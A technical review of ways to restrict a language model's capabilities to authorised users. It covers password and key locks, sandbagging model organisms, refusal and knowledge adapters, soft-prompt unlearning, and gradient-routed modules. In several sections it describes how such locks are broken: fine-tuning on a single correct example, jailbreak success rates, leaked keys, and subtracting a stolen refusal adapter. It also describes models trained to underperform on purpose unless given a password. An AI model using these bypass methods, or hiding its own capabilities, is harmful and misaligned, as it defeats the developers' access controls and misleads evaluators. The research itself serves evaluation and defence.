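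The medical lock did little harm to general ability. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 65.2% to 63.9%. Its score on the science questions of ARC-Challenge fell from 83.1% to 82.3% with the key and 82.1% without. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks open-ended answers out of ten, its score fell from 8.13 to 7.97 with the key and 7.91 without. The TOFU versions lost more, but mainly from learning about the fictitious authors. That step alone lowered Llama 3's MMLU score to 62.7%, and the lock lowered it further to 61.5% with the key and 61.3% without.

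MMLU includes anatomy, clinical knowledge and professional medicine, yet the medical version of Llama 3 scored 63.9% with or without the key. If the model had refused the medical questions, its score without the key should have been lower. Either the lock responds to questions phrased like a patient's and misses exam questions, or the scoring compared only the probabilities of the answer letters and so would not have detected a refusal. In both cases, someone without the key could still access the medical knowledge.

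To test robustness, Liu and colleagues tried wrong keys of 5, 10 and 20 random tokens, with ten keys of each length. All three models refused every restricted question in both experiments. This seems inconsistent with the TOFU answers that leaked without a key, unless a wrong key triggers refusal more reliably than no key. The test is also weak evidence of security, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ keys of ten tokens, and nobody would expect thirty guesses to succeed. Liu and colleagues conclude that only an exact match works, but they drew the wrong keys at random and did not try any that were nearly right. They also did not test jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions) or further training.

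### Restoring locked skills without the password

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their password-locked models on correct answers without using the password. In tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, a single correct answer was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the answers came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often makes mistakes, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but fell short of their own performance with the password, however many examples they had. Recovery was also incomplete when the task was to explain a bug in code. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because the strong model in that task had learned to write better explanations than the ones they used as examples.

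Training on one locked skill often restored others. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models on 512 correct answers from one domain and tested them on the other domains. In maths, the effect spread fully across topics and levels of difficulty. It also spread between programming and maths in a model locked on both, and to a varying degree between subjects in MMLU. Using a separate password for each domain did not prevent this. The researchers suggest that the difference between right and wrong answers in general is more salient to the model than the difference within one subject, such as biology.

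This matters to a developer who wants several independent locks, because a customer who has the password for one domain and permission to fine-tune the model on the company's own data could accidentally restore the model's capabilities in another domain.

Correct answers aren't always available, for instance when a model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people testing it. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for correct ones. This recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining bugs, but only if the locked model was sometimes right before this training. In maths, the model they had locked to imitate Pythia-1B rarely found a correct solution, so few of its attempts were rewarded.

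These locks may be easy to remove because the developer adds them to a finished model. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training very small models, with 18 million weights, to apply chains of simple functions to strings of digits. Some learned the password rule from the start of training, and others learned the task first and the lock afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the amount was still small.

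Taylor and colleagues found much the same in far larger models. Training on a single correct example fully restored both of their locked 70-billion-parameter models. One of the two underperformed only on computer security challenges, where the password raised its score by 13 percentage points and training on one example raised it by about 35. An outsider can therefore get more from a locked model through training than the password would unlock, though some of the gain may be ordinary improvement at the task, since several models without any lock also improved after the same training.

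Training on tasks other than security challenges restored much of the broadly locked model's performance, but it was ineffective against the model locked only on those challenges. Greenblatt and colleagues had likewise found that training on a subject outside the locked set was not very effective. Training on one locked skill seems to weaken the lock on the others, so a developer has some reason to lock as few skills as possible.

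### Locks that are harder to undo

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tried to build a lock that better resists such recovery. Their method adapts circuit breaking, a safety technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful output. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes how to build a lock of this type. The developer first trains an ordinary password lock, then trains the model again so that the vectors in its middle layers point in a different direction from before whenever the password is absent. Besides changing what the model writes, as the ordinary lock does, this lock disturbs the processing that leads up to it, much as Zeng and Lu's lock moves the representations of restricted text.

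Hofstätter and colleagues compared three ways to recover the hidden skill: prompting, fine-tuning, and activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activations. On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the true capability of both the ordinary and the circuit-broken models, while steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked against the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques tended to work better than using one alone, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for determining a model's true capability.

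If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and does not offer fine-tuning, its users can only write prompts, so the prompting result matters most. Against such users, the stronger lock held for code but not for multiple-choice questions. The evidence on ordinary locks is mixed. Taylor and colleagues found prompting unreliable against their models, which closely imitated a real weaker model. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their models resist jailbreaks and consider them a poor test of jailbreaking. How well a password lock on a hosted model resists prompting therefore depends on the task and on how the developer trained the model. Nobody has yet run the same tests on SudoLM's random key.

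### A key that anyone can copy

Few ways of delivering access are as convenient as a text key, which requires no extra weights and no change to the software that runs the model. The key adds ten tokens to a prompt, and requests with and without it can share one copy of the model and one batch. Issuing the key to a new user only requires sending a line of text.

An authorised user can easily pass SudoLM's ten-token key on to someone else. In web security, a credential that gives access to anyone who possesses it is called a bearer token (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). The Internet Engineering Task Force's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* ties each token to a private cryptographic key. The user's software must prove that it holds this key, so a stolen token is useless alone. SudoLM has no equivalent check, so the model responds to the ten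 tokens no matter who sends them.

A leak would also be hard to repair. Liu and colleagues list key leakage as a risk and the single fixed key as a limitation. Because every authorised user has the same key, the developer cannot tell who leaked it or cut off one user. To replace it, the developer would have to retrain the model, as with the 2022 password, and then send everyone the new key.

Several keys would help. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) describes models trained with three keys, one each for general use, programming and maths. Each key unlocked its own role on at least 91% of prompts and another role on at most 10%. The models were small, with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, and each benchmark sample had only about 20 items. On one sample, of maths problems, the larger model solved 67% with its key, while the original model solved 94%. Each key belongs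 to a role rather than a person, so a leaked key still cannot be traced to a user.

Replacing the secret key with readable labels causes other problems. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained SudoLM to compare it with their own method, using labels in the system prompt that name the subjects a user may ask about. On questions about biological, chemical and computer hazards, users with a label for the wrong subject bypassed the restriction 79% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Users with only a public label did so 4% to 18% of the time. This is weak evidence against the original design, because that design uses a random key and only separates users who have it from users who don't. The retrained models also did badly for authorised users. With the right label, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24%, about chance for four options, compared with 68% after ordinary fine-tuning.

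A developer can keep the key from users by having the server check who is logged in and add the key to the prompt. If the server also strips the key from anything users type, an outsider gains nothing by copying it. But the key's secrecy then depends on the system prompt, and OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software security organisation, says developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. Access also depends on the login being secure. *sudoLLM* (2025), which describes a system that marks each query according to the user's authorisation, acknowledges that the system adds no security once a password or access credential leaks.

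## Adapters attached or withheld for each user

A server that checks who is logged in can choose whether to attach an adapter for each user, much as it can add a secret key to the prompt. Access then depends on a hard check outside the model.

An adapter can either supply the restricted capability or block it. A knowledge adapter holds what the model has learned about the restricted domain, and the server attaches it for authorised users. The shared model lacks this material without the adapter. A refusal adapter holds the restriction instead, and the server attaches it for everyone except authorised users. In this case, the shared model contains all of the restricted material.

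### One adapter for each access group

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses knowledge adapters for organisations that already control who may read which documents. In its example, a cardiologist and a member of the finance office at a hospital both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer draws on adapters trained on appointment notes and patient records, while the finance office's answer draws on payroll and supply costs and reveals nothing about patients.

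The developer sorts the documents by who may read them, then trains one LoRA adapter on each group while the base model stays fixed. When a query arrives, a small separate program, the retriever, converts it into a vector and compares it with clusters of sample texts from each group. The retriever ranks the adapters by how well the query fits their clusters, discards any that the user is not authorised to access, and attaches the best one left.

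Fleshman and colleagues tested this on about 1.06 million pages from 21 websites, treating each site as an access group. They gave the model the first half of a page it had trained on and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about each next token. A perplexity of 15 is equivalent to choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, and a perplexity of 1 means the model predicts the text perfectly.

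| | Correct adapter | Retriever's choice, with access | Retriever's choice, no access | Top two adapters averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 2.9 | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.7 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.8 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.4 | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

The retriever picked the correct adapter for 69% to 81% of queries, depending on the model. If recovery is measured in log perplexity, relative to using the correct adapter every time, the recovery fraction is between 0.78 and 0.90. The retriever's mistakes account for the shortfall from 1.

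These figures may exaggerate what users without access lose. The retriever still gives them an adapter trained on a different site, and Gemma's figure of 68.0 suggests that the wrong adapter can itself make results worse. Fleshman and colleagues do not report how the base model does with no adapter.

The method also makes deletion more efficient. The developer can remove a whole group of documents by dropping its adapter, or a single document by retraining only the adapter that learned from it. Fleshman and colleagues found this retraining up to 80 times more efficient than fine-tuning on the whole collection again. Their guarantee that a deleted document contributes nothing to later answers covers only what the adapter learned. If the base model's original training data included the same web page, dropping the adapter does not remove what the base model learned from it.

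The deletion experiment also shows that most of the adapter's benefit came from remembering particular pages, and little from knowing the site's subject or style. With the correct adapter, Llama 2's perplexity on its training pages was 1.8. After Fleshman and colleagues removed pages and retrained the adapter on the rest of the site, perplexity on the removed pages was 11.9, not far below the 15.2 that users without access got. An adapter that remembers pages suits an organisation protecting its documents, but the result is weaker evidence that an adapter could give one class of users a general skill, such as virology.

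Storing many adapters takes space. Fleshman and colleagues report that their adapters have under 0.1% as many weights as the base model, but the setup they describe, a rank-64 LoRA on every linear layer, comes to about 160 million weights in Llama 2 7B, or 2.4%.

### When a user may see several domains

A doctor who also manages a budget may need two adapters at once, but the last column of the table shows that simply averaging them works badly. For Llama 2, the top two adapters included the correct one for 86% of queries, yet averaging the two gave a perplexity of 19.5, worse than the 15.2 for users with no access to the correct adapter.

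*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to serve such users. All three start from security domains, sets of records that require the same credentials.

- Activate trains one LoRA for each domain. If a user may see several domains, the model runs all their adapters and averages the resulting activations.
- Merge trains the same adapters, then combines their weights in advance into one adapter for each combination of domains that some user needs.
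- Union trains a new adapter for each combination, on all the data in it.

They tested the three on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with five datasets. WMDP has questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA has short factual ones. RCV1 contains news stories and PubMedQA covers biomedical research. Each dataset has 3 to 10 domains and 360 to 200,000 training examples.

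Jayaraman and colleagues measure separation in two ways. Their utility gap index is the average of

|U(questions from i, adapter i) − U(questions from i, adapter j)|

over pairs of domains i and j, where U is a score such as accuracy. It measures how much worse the answers get with another domain's adapter. Their domain distinguishability index instead measures how well an auditor can tell which domain's adapter is active. The auditor uses membership inference, a family of attacks that look for records a model finds suspiciously easy to predict because it trained on them. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

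For users with one domain, the distinguishability score was at least 0.93 on four of the datasets, whichever attack the auditor used. The utility gap was smaller and varied more, reaching about 0.50 in accuracy on SimpleQA.

Distinguishability and the utility gap give different results on PubMedQA. Jayaraman and colleagues made its domains by clustering similar texts automatically, so the domains have much the same content. The best attack still identified the active adapter perfectly, but the utility gap was close to zero. Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that distinguishability is the better measure, because it confirms that the server attached the right adapter even when the answers barely differ. This is reasonable for confidential records. But if the aim is to withhold a capability, a gap near zero means the restriction has failed, since a user with the wrong adapter gets biomedical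 answers about as good as those a user with the right one gets.

When each user is allowed to see two domains, the utility gap in accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B depends heavily on the method.

| | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The gaps are small for Activate and Merge because the adapters interfere with one another, which makes authorised users' answers worse without improving outsiders' answers. Beyond two domains, Activate degrades catastrophically and Merge declines more slowly, while Union keeps its gap even with more than four. However, Union requires training for each combination of domains. Ten domains have 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all, although an organisation would need only those that its staff hold. The results come from a single training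 run for each setting.

*AC-LoRA* describes another way to avoid the interference. The method selects adapters by permission and by similarity to the query, much as AdapterSwap does. When it selects more than one, it merges their responses using the similarity scores. It needs no extra training to choose between adapters, and it matched or exceeded the leading methods of mixing LoRAs on two datasets.

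All these systems add their adapters to a finished model. Roland and colleagues instead train their modules with the model from the start, and use a fine-tuned LoRA only as a comparison.

### Adapters that hold the refusal

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) uses adapters to restrict capabilities rather than restore them. It is meant for a chatbot company that sells features such as maths or coding separately. The base model has every feature, and each refusal adapter makes it refuse requests for one of them. When a customer logs in, the server attaches the adapters for every feature that customer has not bought.

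Each adapter is trained with two losses. The utility loss uses ordinary conversations unrelated to any locked feature, and penalises the adapted model when its predictions differ from the original's. The other loss trains the model to refuse, using latent adversarial training to make the refusal robust.

Ordinary refusal training shows the model a restricted question x and rewards a fixed refusal c over the useful answer r. A jailbreak works by finding wording that shifts the model's internal activations away from the region where it refuses. Latent adversarial training skips the search for wording and shifts the activations directly. For each question, it looks for a change δ, up to a fixed size, that makes the useful answer as likely and the refusal as unlikely as possible. With that δ in place, it adjusts the adapter to reduce

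−log p(c | x, δ) − log(1 − p(r | x, δ))

The first term is small when the model is likely to refuse, and the second is small when the model is unlikely to give the useful answer, so the adapter learns to refuse even under the worst disturbance the search found. He and colleagues search for δ in 16 steps, changing the input vectors and four of the model's layers. Training takes 100 steps with two examples each. An adapter has 120 to 130 million weights, or 1.6% to 1.7% of the model.

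### Why merged adapters refuse everything

A model serving a customer who has bought one feature out of four needs three refusal adapters at once, one for each feature the customer hasn't bought. When He and colleagues combined the adapters in the obvious way, by adding their weight changes together, the model repeated "Sorry, sorry" in reply to every prompt, including questions about the feature the customer had paid for.

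Each adapter learns to push the model's activations towards a refusal. The push is strong on the adapter's own subject, but some of it probably reaches other subjects. This spillover is too weak to matter with one adapter, but several adapters push in similar directions, so their effects add up.

Suppose an adapter pushes the model towards refusal with strength 1 on its own subject and 0.3 on any other, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 0.7. With one adapter, the model refuses only questions on that adapter's subject. With three, a question on an unlocked subject gets 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the model wrongly refuses it. A question on a locked subject gets 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6, well above the threshold. Halving the strength of the merged adapter reduces these totals to 0.45 and 0.8, so the model answers the first question and still refuses the second.

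Locket's merging rule makes a reduction of this kind, using the spectral norm of a matrix, which is the most by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. For each layer, let ΔWᵢ be the weight change from adapter i, and let ‖·‖ stand for the spectral norm. The developer sets a cap in advance:

cap = τ · max ‖ΔWᵢ‖

The maximum is over all the adapters the developer has trained, and τ is a number no greater than 1. When a customer logs in, the server adds up the changes for the features that customer lacks:

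ΔW = sum of ΔWᵢ over the locked features

If ‖ΔW‖ exceeds the cap, the server multiplies ΔW by cap / ‖ΔW‖. The merged adapter keeps its direction but is never stronger than the strongest single adapter in that layer.

He and colleagues compared Locket's merging rule with eight existing ones, unlocking one feature of DeepSeek-7B-Math and locking the other three. Seven made the model refuse almost everything. The eighth preserved the unlocked feature but failed to lock the others, which still scored between 0.29 and 0.48 on average. Only Locket's rule kept the unlocked feature at its original level and the locked ones at zero.

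The rule needs careful tuning because the model over-refuses if τ is too high, and users can reach locked features if it is too low. He and colleagues chose a separate value, between 0.45 and 0.9, for each combination of features by checking 100 examples from each test set. A developer trains only one adapter per feature but may therefore have to tune τ for every combination that customers buy.

Another remedy is to prevent the overlap during training. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) describes using one LoRA on a frozen model for a series of unlearning requests, with an extra loss that steers training for each new request towards parts of the LoRA that earlier requests made little use of. *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) extends the idea to separate adapters, training their weight changes to be orthogonal so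 that a developer can add them together without interference. He and colleagues did not include such adapters in their comparison. Orthogonal training might be harder for refusal adapters, since they all have to produce the same refusal.

### How well the refusals hold

In tests with up to four features, every locked feature scored 0.00 in every combination on all three models. The table shows how each feature scores for a customer who has bought only that one of the four. Maths and MMLU scores are accuracies, and the other two measure word overlap with reference answers.

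| Feature bought | DeepSeek-7B-Math, original | DeepSeek-7B-Math, other three locked | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, other three locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| SQL queries | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Summaries | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Customers lose nothing in seven of the eight cases, where the recovery fraction is at least 1. Because the locked score is zero, this fraction is the new score divided by the original. The exception is maths on Llama 3, at 0.82. He and colleagues report a maximum utility loss of 7%, but this is in percentage points. The maths score fell by a quarter, from 0.28 to 0.21, when SQL and MMLU were locked. They attribute this to the maths questions in MMLU, which train the MMLU adapter to refuse some maths.

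Locking works less well as the number of related features grows. He and colleagues locked up to eight features on DeepSeek-7B-Math, taking the later ones from MMLU subjects. With six locked, the model still scored 0.08 to 0.12 on law, history and psychology, so the refusals had begun to fail. With seven locked, the score on philosophy, the only unlocked subject, had fallen from 0.49 to 0.34. The invented numbers above show a similar narrowing of the gap between locked and unlocked questions. Eight adapters with τ at 0.8 would leave a locked question at 0.8 but raise an unlocked one to 0.62, just short of the 0.7 that triggers a refusal.

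The strongest result is robustness to jailbreaks. He et al. tried four jailbreak methods, three of which search automatically for prompts that work, and gave the attacker a copy of the locked model to practise on. No method succeeded more than 5% of the time. Success rates ranged from 12% to 97% against password locks that they trained on the same features. This adds to the evidence that prompting alone can break a hosted password lock, although their version of the lock was weak. On Llama 3, locking maths with a password reduced the SQL score from 0.88 to 0.01, whereas SudoLM's medical lock did little damage to other capabilities.

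The attacks targeted models with one locked feature. He et al. treat this as the hardest test because, they argue, a prompt that defeats a single lock also works when that lock is one of several. But the merging rule shrinks each adapter's contribution, which might make refusals easier to overcome, and they did not run the attacks on merged adapters.

Attaching the adapters takes about a second at login, and answers then start as quickly as before.

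### Soft prompts that induce forgetting

The restriction can be much smaller than an adapter. In *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024) train a soft prompt that makes a model behave as though it had forgotten chosen material. The server puts the prompt in front of every restricted user's query and leaves it out for authorised users.

The loss has three parts:

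L = L(forget) + α · L(retain) + β · L(KL)

L(forget) trains the model to answer questions about the chosen material with a generic word such as "unknown". L(retain) rewards correct answers to everything else, and L(KL) penalises the model when the prompt changes its predictions on that other material.

Bhaila and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all the data, including the data it would later have to forget, and then trained a prompt for each dataset. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

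| | To forget, no prompt | To forget, with prompt | To retain, no prompt | To retain, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews about chosen people | 96.1 | 16.1 | 95.6 | 94.9 |
| Clusters of Yelp reviews | 98.8 | 60.2 | 98.4 | 89.6 |
| Hazardous science, with general science retained | 62.7 | 3.2 | 91.8 | 89.7 |

The prompt works well when the restricted material is easy to recognise, as with named people or hazardous science. It works less well on the Yelp reviews, which are longer and grouped only by similarity. Bhaila and colleagues suggest that the extra context in these reviews makes forgetting harder.

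A score of 3.2% on four-option questions is far below the 25% expected by chance. With the prompt, the model gives answers outside the four options but retains the knowledge. Leaving out the prompt restores the fine-tuned model exactly, because its weights never changed, so the recovery fraction is 1 by design. The "unlearning" in this method is suppression that lasts only while the server keeps adding the prompt.

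The prompt has 30 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, which should make 122,880 numbers, but Bhaila and colleagues report 1.19 million trainable parameters. Both figures are far smaller than Locket's 120 million. They did not test the prompt against jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether it would resist a determined user as well as Locket does.

*CAP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vectors with ordinary text. A small language model reads each query and writes an instruction to go before it, so the method also works on models whose weights the developer cannot access. On hazardous biology questions, it lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 88.8% to 35.9%. Wang, Guo and colleagues also retested Bhaila and colleagues' soft prompt on Qwen2.5-14B, where it lowered biology accuracy from 74.6% to 36.2% but also reduced MMLU accuracy from 79.5% to 70.7%. With CAP, biology accuracy fell to 32.5%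 and MMLU accuracy to 75.9%. Here too, the knowledge returns as soon as the developer removes the module that writes the instructions.

### One user and three features

Suppose a company restricts medicine, law and finance, and has trained one adapter of each kind for each subject. A doctor has permission for medicine only.

| User | Knowledge adapters loaded | Refusal adapters loaded |
|---|---|---|
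| Ordinary user, no permissions | None | Medicine, law, finance |
| Doctor, medicine only | Medicine | Law, finance |
| Auditor, all three | Medicine, law, finance | None |

The doctor needs only one knowledge adapter, so there is no interference. Refusal adapters require two for the same doctor, and the server must merge and cap them so that they don't also block medicine.

The type of adapter determines which users are exposed to the side effects of combining adapters. With knowledge adapters, the auditor is exposed, because the auditor has the most permissions and needs three adapters to work together. Under Union, the company would train a fourth adapter on all three subjects for the auditor. With refusal adapters, the auditor gets the original model unmodified, and any side effects reach the ordinary user, who has bought no features. A company that sells features would probably prefer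 the second outcome.

The two approaches also differ when the company adds a subject. If the company acquires a collection of engineering documents, nobody can use them through the model until it has trained an adapter on them. If the base model already knows engineering and the company decides to restrict the subject, everyone keeps access until the refusal adapter is ready.

### A stolen adapter and a missing one

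Someone who steals a knowledge adapter can use it with any copy of its base model. If the base model is open, as Llama is, the thief can download a copy and get whatever the adapter gave authorised users, without logging in.

An adapter may reveal what it was trained on. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can identify the subject of a LoRA's training data from the adapter alone, most reliably from the activations and text it produces. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tests attacks that try to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. It finds that these attacks are stronger with access to the original base model, because the attacker can see which records became easier to predict after fine-tuning. Of four defences, only dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network during training) and leaving some layers out of the fine-tuning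 reduced the risk while keeping the model useful.

Jayaraman and colleagues' audit relies on the same attacks. Although the PubMedQA domains are too alike for an attack to succeed just by recognising the subject, the audit still separated the active domain's training records from the others, with a score of 0.77 to 1.00 on Llama. An auditor can take this separation as proof that the server attached the right adapter, but a thief could use it to find out whether a given record is in the collection.

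A stolen refusal adapter contains no restricted knowledge. It reveals which subjects the company restricts, and an attacker who also has the base model can use it to practise jailbreaks, though the attackers in He and colleagues' tests already had that advantage. The theft becomes dangerous if the company has released a model with the adapter merged into its weights, because the attacker can then subtract the adapter to recover the original model. Stealing the base model is more serious. Under Locket, the base model has every feature unlocked, while under AdapterSwap it contains nothing from the restricted documents except what it learned before the adapters existed.

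The risks are reversed when the server fails to load an adapter. A doctor whose knowledge adapter is missing gets poor answers about medicine and complains, but an ordinary user whose refusal adapter for law is missing gets full answers about law and may never mention it. Soft prompts that induce forgetting fail in the same way as refusal adapters. A company that uses refusal adapters therefore needs its server to reject a request unless the server can confirm that every required adapter is loaded.

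Neither kind of adapter fully controls text that enters through the prompt. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, point out that a model can repeat sensitive documents it receives from a search tool or the user, whatever its adapters contain. They also argue that one adapter per domain scales poorly as roles and permission levels multiply. They instead change the model's activations according to the user's permission level. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found that 13 of 3,584 dimensions captured 80% of the variation in activations caused by different permission instructions, so each permission needs only a few extra weights. On medical records with four roles and four access levels each, between 0% and 2.5% of answers disclosed something beyond the user's permission.

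## Building a removable module during pretraining

A developer can plan the removable module before pretraining, the initial training in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. During pretraining, the developer steers what the model learns from restricted material into a separate block of weights, which serves as the key. The model has the restricted capability when this block is in place, and should otherwise behave much like one that never saw the material. A developer who instead adds an adapter to a finished model has to accept whatever that model already knows about the restricted domain.

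### Gradient routing

Each step of ordinary training has two passes. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and a loss measures its error. In the backward pass, the training program works back through the network to compute each weight's gradient, or how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Any example can change any weight, so what the model learns about virology spreads through weights it also uses for grammar and chemistry.

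Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which examples can change which weights. They put masks on the backward pass and choose the masks according to what the example contains. At a point v in the network, the gradient becomes

gradient at v = Σ α(v, u) · (gradient at u) · ∂u/∂v

where the sum runs over every point u that directly uses v's output. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 stops the example from influencing anything through that connection. The forward pass stays the same.

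Cloud and colleagues make a capability removable by adding extra neurons to the model, routing restricted examples to them during training, and deleting them at the end. They tried this on a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. These neurons were part of the model's normal width rather than added to it.

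Deleting the neurons damaged the whole model, raising its loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. Cloud and colleagues repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web pages, then trained it on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge came back easily. Afterwards the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology, compared with 0.03 on web pages, so the deletion had removed something specific to virology. But a server that controls access by switching a module on and off between requests can't repair the model each time, so the model has to work well without the module from the start.

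*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces selective gradient masking, a variant of Cloud and colleagues' method. It switches the removable weights off during the forward pass on some of the general text, so the model learns to do without them. Cloud and colleagues block gradients at the neurons' outputs, which distorts the gradients of earlier layers and still lets restricted text change some of the shared weights. Selective gradient masking instead computes all the gradients normally, then sets those of the shared weights to zero whenever the text is restricted.

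Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia so that deleting one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer would remove its knowledge of biology. This training needed about 5% more compute to reach the same loss on general subjects. After the deletion, the model took as long to relearn biology as a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment.

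### A core block and a small block for each domain

Roland and colleagues extend the idea from one removable part to several. They call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of a standard language model contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token's vector separately. GRAM keeps a full-sized MLP block as the core and adds a much smaller one for each restricted domain. The output of the layer is

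h(out) = E₁(h(in)) + m₂E₂(h(in)) + … + m_N E_N(h(in))

E₁ is the core block, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. In GRAM, labels determine which modules are on during training, and the developer chooses which are on when serving users, whereas some models learn which blocks to use for each token.

The label on each batch of training text determines which blocks run and which weights change. In the table, "core" includes the attention blocks and all the other shared weights.

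| Training batch | Blocks that run | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, sometimes with one random module | Everything that ran |
| Restricted domain | Core and that domain's module | The module always, the core sometimes |

Roland and colleagues control this process with three settings:

- Auxiliary spread is the probability that a restricted batch also changes the core. At 0, the core learns nothing directly from restricted text. Higher values improve the model's performance but let more of the restricted capability into the core.
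- Core robustness is the probability that a random module runs on a batch of general text. It teaches the model to handle general text equally well with a module on or off.
- Auxiliary factor determines how often training draws on each restricted domain, relative to the domain's natural share of the data. When it rises, the model sees less general text, so the total compute stays the same.

To serve a user, the developer runs the core with the modules that user may access. Before releasing the weights publicly, the developer can delete the modules from the file.

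### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure capability by loss on text the model has not seen. Raw losses are hard to compare across subjects and model sizes, because each further reduction takes more compute than the one before. They therefore convert each loss into an amount of training. The yardstick, or baseline, is an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data, including the restricted domains:

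compute ratio = (baseline training steps needed to match the model's loss) / (baseline training steps needed to match the baseline's final loss)

Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps. If a model with its virology module removed predicts virology text as well as the baseline did after 10,000 steps, the model's compute ratio on virology is 0.5. Roland and colleagues estimate the step counts by fitting a curve to the baseline's losses, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of steps. The curve extends past the end of training, so a model that does better than the fully trained baseline gets a ratio above 1.

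Much of what makes virology papers predictable is ordinary English and general science, which the baseline learns early and a model can learn without reading any virology. A ratio of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the capability is left. It is more useful to compare the ratio with that of a model trained on filtered data, which shows how low the ratio goes when the restricted text was never in the training data.

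Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on short children's stories, using a model with 26 million weights and treating four of 48 topics as restricted. The topic of alien encounters scored 0.99 with its module on and 0.69 with it off, which was almost the same as when they filtered those stories out. They also gave the model the opening of a story in which a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring noise. The model had Samuel find a small alien in his yard when the module was on, and see tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

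In further runs on the stories, raising the auxiliary spread setting from 0 to 1 improved the score on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but also raised the score on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. With the core robustness setting at 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories when every module was off and only 0.87 when one was on. Moderate values brought both scores to about 0.93. At 1, the core came to depend on the modules and scored 0.79 without them.

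### Four restricted domains in one training run

The main experiment uses models with 800 million weights. The general data contain 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The restricted domains are virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each, or 0.25% of the total. The data for three of these domains consist of scientific papers, so Roland and colleagues included papers on other subjects in the general data so that the model could also learn the format of a paper from unrestricted text.

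Each module has 49.2 million weights and is a tenth as wide as the core block. The four modules add 197 million weights and make the stored model about a quarter larger, but a user with access to one domain runs only one of them. The auxiliary spread was 0.5, so about half the restricted batches also changed the core.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with four other ways to produce the same five capability profiles, one with no restricted domain and four with one each:

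- Data filtering trains five models from scratch, each without the domains its users may not access.
- The LoRA method trains one model on general text alone, freezes it, and trains a LoRA for each domain on a mixture of general and restricted text. Each LoRA has about as many weights as a GRAM module.
- Full fine-tuning starts from a similar general model and trains a separate copy for each domain.
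- MaxEnt, an unlearning method from *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), starts from a model trained on everything. It trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens when it reads restricted text. Each profile needs its own unlearned copy.

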